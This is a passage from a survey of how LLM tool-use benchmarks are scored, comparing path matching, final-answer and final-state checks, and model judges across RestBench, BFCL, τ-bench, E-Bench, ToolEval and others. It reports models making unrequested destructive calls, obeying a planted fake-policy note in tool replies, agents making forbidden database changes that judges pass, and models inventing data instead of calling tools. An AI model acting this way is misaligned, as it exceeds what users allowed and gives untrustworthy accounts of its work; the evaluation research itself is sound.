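Gao, Huang and colleagues dropped the path measure in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) and had GPT-4o judge the runs. They trained models to try out unfamiliar tools before using them, which raised the TMDB success rate of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 69% to 86%. GPT-4o scored 80% without this training.

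Min and colleagues kept the original subsequence test. The table puts their best TMDB result beside the others.

| System and language model | TMDB success | TMDB path | Spotify success | Spotify path | Path measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RestGPT, text-davinci-003 (2023) | 75.0% | 79.0% | 72.7% | 74.5% | Gold path in order |
| RestGPT, GPT-4o-mini (2025) | 83.0% | 49.0% | 61.4% | 57.9% | Share of gold tools, as described |
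| ToolCoder, GPT-4o-mini (2025) | 85.0% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 78.9% | Share of gold tools, as described |
| ToolCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2025) | 96.0% | 91.0% | Not given | Not given | Share of gold tools, as described |
| DeepAgent, QwQ-32B, right tools given (2025) | 89.0% | 94.8% | 75.4% | 92.0% | Probably partial credit |
| GOAT, Vicuna-13B (2025) | 17.0% | 14.0% | 29.8% | 33.3% | Gold path in order |
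| ToolMaster, Qwen2.5-7B (2026) | 86.0% | None | Not given | None | None |

ToolMaster is Gao and colleagues' system. GOAT's low scores partly reflect its much older language model. Without GOAT's training, the same model satisfied no requests. GOAT's TMDB success rate is higher than its correct-path score, so at least three of its 17 successes did not follow the gold path.

Even with the same definition, scores can be hard to reproduce. Song and colleagues reported 9% success and 15% correct paths for RestGPT with Vicuna-13B on TMDB. When Min and colleagues ran the released code, they got 1% and 0%.

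They also applied the test to API-Bank's planning level. A trained Llama-7B found the correct path for 42% of the tasks and succeeded on 38%. API-Bank's own score for correct calls was 42.2%. That score is based on individual calls, so it doesn't measure how many requests the model completed.

For their own benchmark, GOATBench, Min and colleagues replaced the subsequence test with an overlap score, which is the number of distinct API functions in both the model's path and the gold path, divided by the number in at least one of them. On tasks that combine several tools, a trained Llama3-8B scored 59.4% for overlap and GPT-4.1 scored 22.7%, but GPT-4.1 had the higher success rate, at 27.4% against 12.3%.

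GPT-4.1 also judged success, so it may have favoured its own answers. The overlap scores are biased towards Llama, because the same automatic process produced both Llama's training data and the first draft of the benchmark. Training on that data probably taught Llama which functions the process tends to choose, raising its path score more than its ability to satisfy the request.

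## Scoring the final answer or the final state

A scorer can also check what the calls achieved, regardless of which calls the model made. If the user asked a question, the scorer compares the model's answer with a reference answer. If the user wanted something changed, it compares the data after the run with the data a correct run would leave. Both methods accept sequences of calls that the annotators never thought of, but they also pass some bad runs.

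### Final answers in NESTFUL

In NESTFUL's poster problem, the model must find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The table shows the gold path next to a path that halves the area by multiplying.

| Step | Gold path | Alternative path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `square_area(3.4)` | `square_area(3.4)` | 11.56 |
| 2 | `divide(11.56, 2)` | `multiply(11.56, 0.5)` | 5.78 |
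| 3 | `divide(5.78, pi)` | `divide(5.78, pi)` | 1.8398 |
| 4 | `sqrt(1.8398)` | `sqrt(1.8398)` | 1.3564 |

The alternative path fails a full sequence match because its second call differs from the gold one, but passes a final-answer match. Basu and colleagues call the final-answer score "win rate", which is the share of runs in which all calls are valid and running them gives exactly the gold answer.

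The two scores can be far apart. The table shows three models' results with one or three worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Examples | Full sequence match | Final-answer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 28% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 28% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 9% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 29% | 60% |
| xLAM-8x22b | 1 | 12% | 3% |
| xLAM-8x22b | 3 | 17% | 6% |

With one example in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower than xLAM-8x22b on full sequence match but reached the right answer about 14 times as often. Two more examples helped DeepSeek-V3 a lot, probably because it learned from them NESTFUL's notation for passing results from one call to another. As far as the researchers knew, none of the open models had been trained on this notation.

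xLAM's scores are strange, because a series of calls identical to the gold path should also produce the gold answer. One possible explanation is that the sequence match compares only function names and parameter values. To run the calls, the program also needs each call's label. A model that got the labels wrong could match the gold path and still fail when the calls ran.

Final-answer match can also pass a run that didn't make the proper calls. Basu and colleagues tested some models as ReAct agents, which see each result before making the next call. Mixtral-8x22B reached the right answer on 30% of the tasks this way, up from 7% when it wrote all its calls at once after one example. But the researchers found that the best models occasionally relied on their own knowledge instead of calling a function. In the poster problem, a model could halve 11.56 without calling a function and use 5.78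 in the next call. The radius would still be correct, but the test would no longer show that the model can chain those calls. This is easy with arithmetic, but no model can work out a Spotify user's id without calling a function.

A wrong method can also give the right answer by coincidence. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the difference between the squares of 4 and 3, which is 16 − 9 = 7. A model that added 4 and 3 would also get 7. This is much less likely with an answer like 1.3564, but an exact comparison of long decimals can fail a model that used the right method. If a model used 3.14 for pi in the poster problem, it would get 1.3567 and be marked wrong.

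### Comparing the data after a run

For requests that change something, state-based scoring works as follows:

1. The scorer resets the database to fixed starting contents.
2. It runs the reference calls on one copy and saves the resulting data.
3. The model receives the request and a fresh copy, and makes calls until it stops.
4. The scorer removes details that can differ between correct runs, such as timestamps and randomly generated ids.
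5. It compares the two sets of data. If they are the same, the run passes.

Suppose a benchmark simulates Spotify and the "Love Mariah" request names the three songs. The table shows how six runs would score under the state comparison and the Correct Path Rate.

| Run | Gold path in order? | Same final state? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `GET /me` before `GET /search` | No | Yes |
| Adds the songs one at a time | Yes | Yes |
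| Adds songs by the wrong artist | Yes | No |
| Gives the playlist the wrong name | Yes | No |
| Also deletes one of the user's old playlists | Yes | No |
| Creates a spare playlist, then deletes it | Yes | Yes |

The state comparison scores the first five runs correctly. It also detects the deleted playlist, which no list of required calls would reveal. Whether the last run should pass depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure tidiness as well as results.

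The original request doesn't specify which Mariah Carey songs to use, so a model that picks different ones from the reference run will fail. Designers can rewrite the request so that it has only one correct outcome, or check conditions, such as whether a playlist called "Love Mariah" contains exactly three tracks, all by Carey. AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, takes the second approach. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, its test programs check the final database and also catch unintended changes.

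State-based scoring doesn't work for requests that only read data, so these requests need a second check. When a user asks how many movies Sofia Coppola has directed, a correct run leaves the database unchanged, but so does a run that gives the wrong answer or makes no calls.

### The multi-turn tests in BFCL

BFCL's multi-turn tests combine a state comparison with a check on what the model looked up. Version 4 of the leaderboard still includes them and, according to Gorilla's page for the software, adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

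The multi-turn tests use eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency, with 128 functions in total. There are 200 conversations, each in four versions: a base version, one that withholds a function the model needs, one that withholds a parameter it needs, and one with a long context. The base conversations average 3.7 user turns and 5.7 reference calls, or about 1.6 calls per turn, so long chains within a turn must be rare, though a later turn can depend on an earlier one.

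Kovalenko and Redchych read the code of the checker. After each turn, it applies two tests:

- The services the model used must have the same public data as a second set of services on which the program ran the reference calls.
- Every result that the reference calls returned in that turn must also appear among the results that the model's calls have returned so far, in any order.

The second test covers requests that only read data. By the researchers' counts, 432 of the 734 turns in the base version change something and three need no call, which leaves 299 turns that only read. If a user asks for a share price, the model must have made a call that returned it. A turn fails if it needs a call and the model makes none.

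However, this test checks the replies the model received, not what it told the user. A model could look up the right price, report the wrong one and still pass. RestGPT made this kind of error with "A BEST", since a call had already returned the right song.

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test differently, saying that every essential call must appear with the correct parameters. A run that gets the same result from a different call would pass under one description and fail under the other. Kovalenko and Redchych's account is probably more reliable for the released checker, since it comes from the code.

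The checker also skips some data, such as the file system's current folder, so a model can move to the wrong folder without penalty unless a later call reveals the mistake. The code contains a test for the order of calls, but it is switched off.

### Unneeded calls in successful runs

Kovalenko and Redchych replayed models' runs to measure how many harmful extra calls the BFCL checker misses. They called a function destructive if its effect can't be undone or touches someone else, such as by erasing a file, sending a message, spending money or braking a car. Under their stricter score, a run fails if it makes a destructive call that isn't in the reference, or repeats a call whose effect then happens twice, such as posting the same message again. The table shows results from November 2026.

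| Model | Base: BFCL score | Base: stricter score | All four versions: BFCL score | All four versions: stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 41.4% | 36.1% |

Salesforce trained the small xLAM models to call functions. The larger xLAM model beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on BFCL's own score, but Sonnet leads on the stricter score because it made fewer unrequested destructive calls in the base conversations (17, against 48 for xLAM). Many of these calls occurred when the function a model needed was missing and it used a destructive one instead.

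Some of the points lost under the stricter score may come from valid alternatives, which gold paths also penalize. For example, if the reference moves a file, a model that copies the file and deletes the original gets the same result but is penalized for the deletion.

In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) prompted the unneeded call directly, by adding a note to a tool's reply with a made-up policy that told the model to use a function the user hadn't asked for. They ran 11 models on 197 of the base conversations, and on average the models followed the note in 27.8% of them. When a model succeeded both with and without the note, it had still made the suggested call 14.5% of the time, and BFCL scored those runs as fully correct.

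The checker can also unfairly penalize models that ask for permission, because its scripted user never answers. In 322 of the 734 base turns, the reference solution takes a destructive action without asking first. When Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a user script that answers questions, Claude Haiku 5.5's average rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, while models that rarely asked questions gained almost nothing. However, most of the questions asked for clarification rather than permission. Even with a user who could give permission, Haiku had it for only 3.8% of its destructive calls.

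### What a high BFCL score shows

An 8-billion-parameter model probably isn't better than Claude Sonnet 5.5 at using software in general. Its score more likely comes from training on similar tasks. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B partly on BFCL's own reference runs, which raised its multi-turn score from 11.25% to 85%, above Claude Opus 4.5 (61.25%) and Gemini 3 Pro (53.75%) on the same test.

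The researchers tested the models on conversations kept out of training, but these may have been similar to the training conversations. All the overall scores are multiples of 1.25%, which implies 80 test conversations. The scores for the four versions imply that they contributed 18, 17, 22 and 23 of the 80 respectively, as might happen in a random draw from all 800. In that case, most of the test conversations would have had a close variant in the training set, such as the same conversation with a function withheld. The result is better evidence of how well a model can learn BFCL's services than of how it would chain calls to services it has never seen.

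Scores for the same model also vary between studies. For Llama-xLAM-2-8B, Waqas and colleagues and Kovalenko and Redchych got almost the same base score (77.2% and 77.0%). For Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before each call, they got 43.1% and 52.0%. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran Qwen3-8B a second time, with extra hints that made no measurable difference, 147 of the 800 conversations changed from pass to fail or the reverse. These changes almost cancelled out, so the average only rose from 41.4% to 42.0%. A model's results on individual tasks can therefore change between runs even when its average is stable.

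### τ-bench and pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score for this kind of reliability. It tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer. The tested model gets tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a written policy it must follow.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The correct outcome is to return the bottle and tell her the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score for a run is:

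r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the model's messages contain all the required information. A model that returns the bottle but leaves out one of the figures scores 0. Looking up extra orders doesn't affect the first factor, because reading doesn't change the database.

The second factor is a simple text search, so it can make mistakes. A message that gave the refund as $154.04 would pass because it contains "54.04". Unlike BFCL's checker, though, the search covers what the customer was told.

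The database comparison only works if each task has one correct outcome, so the customer's instructions have to specify every choice, including the payment method. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with low success rates. When they later read 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, they traced four to remaining typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they then fixed.

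A run can also pass without being fully correct. If a model returns the bottle without getting the customer's confirmation, it breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state. Another experiment suggests that the shop tasks depend little on the policy. Without the policy, GPT-4o's score on these tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. On the airline tasks, which have more unusual rules, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

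Pass^k is the chance that a model solves the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. If a model solves a task in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The more common pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves a task in six of eight attempts. These form 28 pairs, and both attempts succeed in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 53.6%. Both fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96.4%.

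| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing code that has tests. A customer-service agent gets only one chance with each customer, and a cancelled flight may be hard to restore, so pass^k is the better measure there.

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task were equally hard, with a 61% chance of success on each attempt, pass^8 would be about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only rarely.

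### E-Bench's results

E-Bench also compares databases, but its tasks involve far more changes. A correct run changes 24.9 rows on average, and up to 221 for Tencent Meeting, where one request can require inviting many people and updating their schedules. The final data must match the reference exactly, so a model that invites 40 people but misses one fails, just as it would if it had invited nobody.

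In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues gave 11 models three attempts at each of the 323 tasks. They repeated the test with an extra tool that let the models write Python programs to make the calls. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average | At least one success (pass@3) | Three successes (pass^3) | Average with code | Pass^3 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 77.6% | 65.8% |
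| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 69.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | 64.7% | 22.0% | 62.5% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% | 47.7% | 25.4% |

Kimi K3 had the best average without code, 73.79%. It solved 190 tasks in all three attempts, 93 in one or two, and 40 in none. It is clearly able to solve those 93 tasks, so its failures on them are due to inconsistency.

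Every model had a higher average score when it called the tools from code. Across all 11 models, the average rose from 54.6% to 63.9%, and the number of tool calls a model issued per task fell from about 60 to 16, because one program can make many calls. The gains were largest on tasks that involve collecting and filtering a lot of data, where a loop is less likely than a model to skip an item. They were smallest on tasks that depend on an exact limit, such as whether a meeting room is big enough. Much of the difficulty of a long series of calls therefore seems to come from routine work, such as going through every item.

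The effect of code on reliability is less certain because some tasks may be missing from the scores. The averages with code are consistent with all 323 tasks, but for nine of the 11 models, the pass@3 and pass^3 scores with code correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 284. For example, GPT-5.5's pass^3 of 66.9% is 190 out of 284. If 39 tasks are missing and GPT-5.5 would have failed all of them, its pass^3 would be 58.8%, hardly better than without code. Under the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.8's would be 60.4%, still well above its 50.8% without code.

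Without code, models that made more calls tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.57 across models and databases). Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model with few calls has often acted before finding all the relevant data. This is a reason to be careful with efficiency scores that count every call beyond a reference path as waste.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote E-Bench's tasks and created the reference states by making the changes that count as correct. To catch mistakes, the researchers had three models with full access to the data try each task, and kept the task only if at least two made changes consistent with the reference. One of the three was Opus 4.7, so a wrong reference could pass if Opus 4.7 misread its own request the same way both times and one other model agreed.

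### Errors in the checks

An outcome check can fail even when its reference is correct, because it can pass a model that does nothing. In τ-bench, the model should refuse some requests, such as one to change a ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow anyone to change. The correct final database is then the same as the original, so an empty reply gets full marks if the task also has no required output. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* that an earlier review of such tests, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, reported that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. E-Bench avoids this problem because its designers discarded every task that doesn't change the database.

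Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 simulated tools that are supposed to change data, drawn from four benchmarks. They confirmed seven faults in the tools and one in a scoring method. Their automatic checker missed most of the faults they planted to test it, so there may be other faults.

MedAgentBench, which simulates a medical records system, has a scoring fault. When a model tries to add something to a patient's record, the benchmark returns a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but the record doesn't change. The MedAgentBench paper explains this simplification, but the tested model isn't told. The scorer then treats the success message as evidence that the change took place. The score for these tasks therefore measures whether the model sent the right request, which is closer to comparing calls than to checking the final state. The benchmark also can't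 test a chain in which the model later reads back what it wrote.

In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, one tool adds data to a customer's phone plan. According to its description, it works only on active lines, but the code for this check is disabled. When Bellibatlu and colleagues used it on a suspended line, it added 40 GB and billed the customer $80. They built 1,120 runs in which a model makes this mistake. The scorer passed every one, because the reference calls go through the same faulty tool and produce the same wrong data. When the researchers repaired the tool, the scorer failed the repaired version. But none of the benchmark's own reference paths uses the tool on a suspended line, so the fault doesn't show that any published score is wrong.

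A tool can also discard information that a scorer needs. AgentDojo, another benchmark that scores the final state, has a tool for reserving a rental car that includes the end of the rental period in its success message but doesn't store it. A model could book the car for a week instead of a day, and the database would look the same.

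## Scoring by human raters and model judges

Some requests have neither a usable gold path nor a final state that a program can check. In one of ToolBench's example requests, someone wants cat facts and basketball news as inspiration for a kitten's name. The request has no reference answer, the calls change no data, and many different calls would help. So benchmark makers have either people or a model judge review the run and decide whether it satisfied the user. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's run.

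### RestBench's human raters

In RestBench, Song and colleagues relied on people to decide whether each result satisfied the user.

The paper describes this procedure in one sentence and omits how many people rated each run, what instructions they had, and how often they agreed. The main results cover eight working systems and 157 tasks, so the raters had about 1,250 runs to judge.

These details could affect the scores. When RestGPT named the album "A BEST" instead of the song, a rater who saw only the reply would probably have believed it. Raters who knew which runs came from RestGPT could have favoured it, since it was the researchers' own system. Some cases are also a matter of opinion, such as whether a "Love Mariah" playlist with three versions of the same Christmas song counts as a success. Without the raters' instructions, other researchers can't apply the same standard, so success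 rates from different RestBench papers are only roughly comparable.

### ToolEval's pass rate

ToolBench's test requests have no gold paths because Qin and colleagues considered them infeasible to write. They also thought human rating would take too long, so they built ToolEval, which uses ChatGPT as a judge.

The verdict depends partly on whether the request is solvable. A request counts as solvable if, for example, at least one of the available tools could help with it. It counts as unsolvable if no tool is relevant or if the request contains invalid information, such as a bad email address. ToolBench's requests could contain invalid information because the prompt used to generate them told ChatGPT to make up details.

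In runs scored by ToolEval, the tested model finishes by giving a final answer or by calling a function to give up.

| Request | What the tested model did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Answered the request completely | Pass |
| Solvable | Got useful information but gave an incomplete answer, refused or gave up | Fail |
| Solvable | Gave up after only a few calls | Fail |
| Solvable | Tried all the APIs, got nothing useful, then refused or gave up | Pass |
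| Solvable | Gave an answer that the judge can't assess | Unsure |
| Unsolvable | Solved the request after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Refused or gave up | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Made up an answer and claimed success | Fail |

ChatGPT judges each run at least four times, and the majority verdict counts.

The rules let a model pass by giving up so that it doesn't lose points for broken APIs. This is fair to the model, but it means the pass rate isn't a success rate, since some passes leave the user with nothing. The rules also treat partial failures more harshly than total ones. Suppose the user also wants a hotel for the kitten's party. If every tool is down, a model that tries them all and gives up will pass. If only the hotel tool is down, the model gets some useful information but can't answer completely, so it fails.

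### ToolEval's win rate

The pass rate doesn't show how well a model handled a request, so ToolEval also compares pairs of runs. (This "win rate" is unrelated to NESTFUL's, which is a final-answer match.) If one run passed and the other failed, the passing run wins. Otherwise, ChatGPT chooses between them using six criteria:

- **Information:** a significantly richer answer is better.
- **Accuracy:** the answer should correctly describe what the model did and what failed.
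- **Reasons:** if the request remains unsolved, a detailed explanation is better.
- **Milestones:** reaching more intermediate goals is better.
- **Exploration:** trying more potentially useful APIs is better.
- **Cost:** if both runs used the same number of APIs, fewer repeated calls are better.

ToolEval's exploration criterion rewards API calls that RestBench counts as unnecessary. If a model looked through Mariah Carey's albums as well as searching for her songs, RestBench would record extra calls, while ToolEval's judge could prefer the run. The criterion may also favour depth-first search.

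The main results compare each system with ChatGPT using ReAct and count a tie as half a win. ChatGPT with depth-first search won 56.9% of its comparisons and tied 14.7%, for a win rate of 64.3%. Pass rate and win rate can rank systems differently. ToolLLaMA with depth-first search had a higher pass rate than GPT-4 with ReAct (66.7% against 57.2%) but a lower win rate (60.0% against 64.4%).

### How well ToolEval agreed with people

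Qin and colleagues compared ChatGPT's verdicts with those of human raters on runs from 300 test requests. ChatGPT's verdicts matched the human ones on 87.1% of the pass verdicts and 80.3% of the comparisons.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The three systems in the pass comparison had an average pass rate of about 68%. If people also passed 68% of the runs, a judge that passed the same share at random would agree with them about 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

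kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it would be about 0.71, which is good but less impressive than the raw agreement of 87.1% suggests.

Qin and colleagues were surprised to find that human experts often disagreed about which of two paths was better. One expert might prefer a path that reaches the answer in a few calls, while another prefers one that checks the information with every available API. The researchers don't report how often the experts disagreed, so it's hard to know how close 80.3% agreement comes to the best a judge could do. The exploration criterion resolves this disagreement by rule, favouring the path that checks more.

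### The same requests, different labels

In February 2024, Guo and colleagues tested how stable the verdicts of ToolBench's original judge were for *StableToolBench*. They ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 single-tool requests three times without depth-first search and three times with it.

| Run | Unsolvable requests | Solved answers | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search, run 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
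| Without search, run 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Without search, run 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
| With search, run 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| With search, run 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| With search, run 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

The number of requests counted as unsolvable ranged from 23 to 68, although the requests were the same every time. The number of answers counted as solved, which should reflect the tested model's ability, hardly changed.

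On average, the search added 33 passes per 200 requests. It also added 30 "unsolvable" labels, but only about one solved answer, so most of its apparent advantage in this test seems to come from the labels. The two methods' ranges don't overlap, so the difference isn't just random variation. Perhaps the longer runs contained more failed calls, which led the judge to label the requests unsolvable.

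According to Guo and colleagues, an unsolvable request passes automatically, but under Qin and colleagues' rules, a made-up answer fails. The automatic pass doesn't explain why 66 requests passed in the first run without the search, because the published labels allow at most 62 passes, even if every "unsure" verdict is counted as a pass.

The win rate was no steadier. The second run with the search passed 27 more requests than the first run without it, but won only 48% of the comparisons between the two runs.

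### StableToolBench's new judge

Guo and colleagues fixed in advance which requests counted as solvable. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 each classified every request by whether the available tools were enough to complete it, which is a stricter test than whether one tool could help. The researchers kept a request if "more than two" of the three models classified it as solvable, which literally means all three. This left 765 of the 1,100 requests.

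The filter kept 79% of the single-tool requests but only 58% of those that combine several tools. It may also have removed some chained requests, because the models were prompted to reject any request that "needs more information to solve", and in a chained task an earlier call may supply that information.

GPT-4 Turbo then replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge of the answers. To compare the judges, three people labelled a sample of the questions the judges had to answer. The table shows how often each model was right.

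| Judge | Is the request solvable? (100 questions) | Does the answer solve it? (50) | Which run is better? (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Claude 2 | 71% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-4 Turbo was clearly better than GPT-3.5 at comparing runs. When judging answers, it got only three more right out of 50 and was wrong on about a quarter. GPT-3.5's 68% on judging answers is far below the 87.1% agreement that Qin and colleagues reported, although the samples and questions were different.

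The new pass rate is the average score across answers. The published scores are 1 for "solved", 0.5 for "unsolved" and 0 for "unsure", so a clear failure would score higher than a doubtful answer. Guo and colleagues repeat these values on the project's website, but the last two are almost certainly swapped. ToolLLaMA without the search scored 25.2% on one group of requests. Under the published values, about half of its answers would have to be "unsure", but the old judge gave that label to between 5% and 11% of answers in the six runs above.

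With the fixed set of requests, the new judge and the virtual server, depth-first search still raised GPT-3.5's average from 46.6% to 63.0%. The researchers ran each system once and judged its answers three times, so their margins of error, mostly around one point, reflect variation in the judge's scoring but not variation between runs of the tested model.

### Judging only the answer

*MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a reference answer. It has 600 requests for 188 tools on 33 MCP servers. The requests fall into six equal groups, by whether they need one server or several and whether they need a single call, independent calls or chained calls.

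The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, sees the request, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, but not the calls. The researchers deliberately recorded no gold paths. They prepared the reference answers as follows:

1. A language model attempts each request several times.
2. A model judge works out how often it succeeds.
3. Human experts review the requests with low success rates. They can rewrite the request, correct the answer or write a new one.

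The judge is instructed to focus on the user's main need, ignore formatting, and accept a sufficient answer even if it is less detailed than the reference. It is also instructed to treat specific outside data in an answer as proof that the model used a tool, which is risky because a model can invent such data. If the true value is fixed, comparing the answer with the reference reveals an invented value. If the value changes over time, the reference holds the value from the day of annotation, so a correct new value and an invented one may both differ from it.

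Three experts checked 60 of the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on 55 (91.7%), with a kappa of 0.73, and the experts were unanimous on 52. This is a good result, but with so few items the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. All 60 answers also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the check can't show whether the judge is equally accurate for other models, including o3-mini, which is the judge and scored about 50% on the benchmark.

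Qwen3-235B had the highest score, 64.7%, when it used ReAct. It scored only 40.2% with its built-in function calling, partly because it often answered without making a necessary call. A judge that sees only the answer can catch this failure when the answer lacks the data the call would have returned.

### Faults that never reach the answer

Other faults don't show up in the answer. Mohammadi (2026) measured this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program created 300 faulty ones, each with a single added mistake. In some of the faulty runs, the agent refunds a customer without first checking whether the order is eligible.

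A judge based on a 14-billion-parameter model received only the request and the final reply. It flagged 45% of the faulty runs that still ended in the right refund or escalation, but also 33% of the correct runs. For the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from, so it wasn't detecting those faults.

When Mohammadi showed the same model every step with instructions to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the correct runs. It was much worse at checking the agent's reply, where it detected only 9 of 50 invented promises. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged every correct run. Scripted runs with one planted mistake are tidier than real ones, and larger judges might do better. Still, the comparison shows that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is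 shown and what the prompt tells it to check.

### Do judges get worse as tasks get harder?

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on requests that need two to five calls. Five models planned the calls without running them. The judges and a rule-based scorer, which compared each plan with a gold path, then marked the plans for choice of tools, parameter names, order and coverage of the request. The researchers measured how close the judges' marks came to the scorer's.

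Each request had an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions were worded more vaguely but had the same gold path. Every judge agreed less with the scorer on the hard versions. When the judges weren't given the gold path, their agreement with the scorer on hard requests was mostly between 77% and 82%, and the largest judges did little better than the smallest.

Even these figures overstate how well the judges perform. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an agreement score equal to the plans' average mark. For Llama-3.3-70B's plans, this average was 84.5% on hard requests, and the six judges scored between 83.3% and 84.6%, so they were no more useful than giving every plan full marks. The judges did somewhat better than that on weaker plans, such as those of SmolLM3-3B, where full marks would have scored 65.5% and the judges scored 69% to 73%.

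Showing the judges the gold path helped some of them but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. In one task, a user wants the growth rate of bacteria in some cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The plan left out the call for the shelf life. Gemini gave it full marks for order when shown the gold path and half marks when not. In another test, the researchers gave Gemini a gold path from a different request. On hard requests, its agreement was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong path, and 84.6% with no path.

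Combining all six judges didn't help either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote, like ToolEval's, can remove random errors but not shared ones.

The scorer causes some of the disagreement because it compares calls position by position. One plan received only a third of the marks for order because two independent calls were swapped. People who checked the scorer's marks on 120 hard requests agreed with 92.7% of them, but only one person checked each request.

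### Consistent but wrong

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations in τ²-bench and scored them with both a model judge and the benchmark's own state comparison. When the judge scored a conversation again, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the state comparison on only 56.2% of conversations, so at least one method was wrong about the rest.

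In 11 conversations, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. A model judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what information it was given, and including the company's policy didn't help. A stronger judge still passed six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the database should have changed with whether it did. The sample is small, but these are the kind of mistake a company would most want to catch.

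Model judges can also be too strict. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested one on 80 tasks in which models operate several applications. The judge failed five of the 20 tasks that people had passed, and passed none that people had failed. Researchers therefore can't correct a judge's scores by assuming that they are always too high.

High agreement can also depend on which runs are chosen. The judge in *ParaAgent* (2026) matched human labels for quality, faithfulness and usefulness on 81% to 89% of 100 runs. All 100 were reference runs, so a judge that approved everything might also have scored well.

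### Judges against fixed checks

Fixed checks make mistakes as well. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline part of τ-bench, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of tests in which models use websites and applications. The audit found that five of 23 failed runs in WebArena, which checks answers and web pages, should have passed, but it found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed runs in WorkArena, which checks stored records.

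Fixed checks are still better wherever they can test what the user asked for. A researcher who finds a wrong answer key can correct it and rescore every model. A model judge's mistakes are harder to find and may affect some models more than others, and a new version of the judge can change the scores. Researchers also need to test the judge against human labels, using runs from several models and enough failed runs to show whether it can recognize them.

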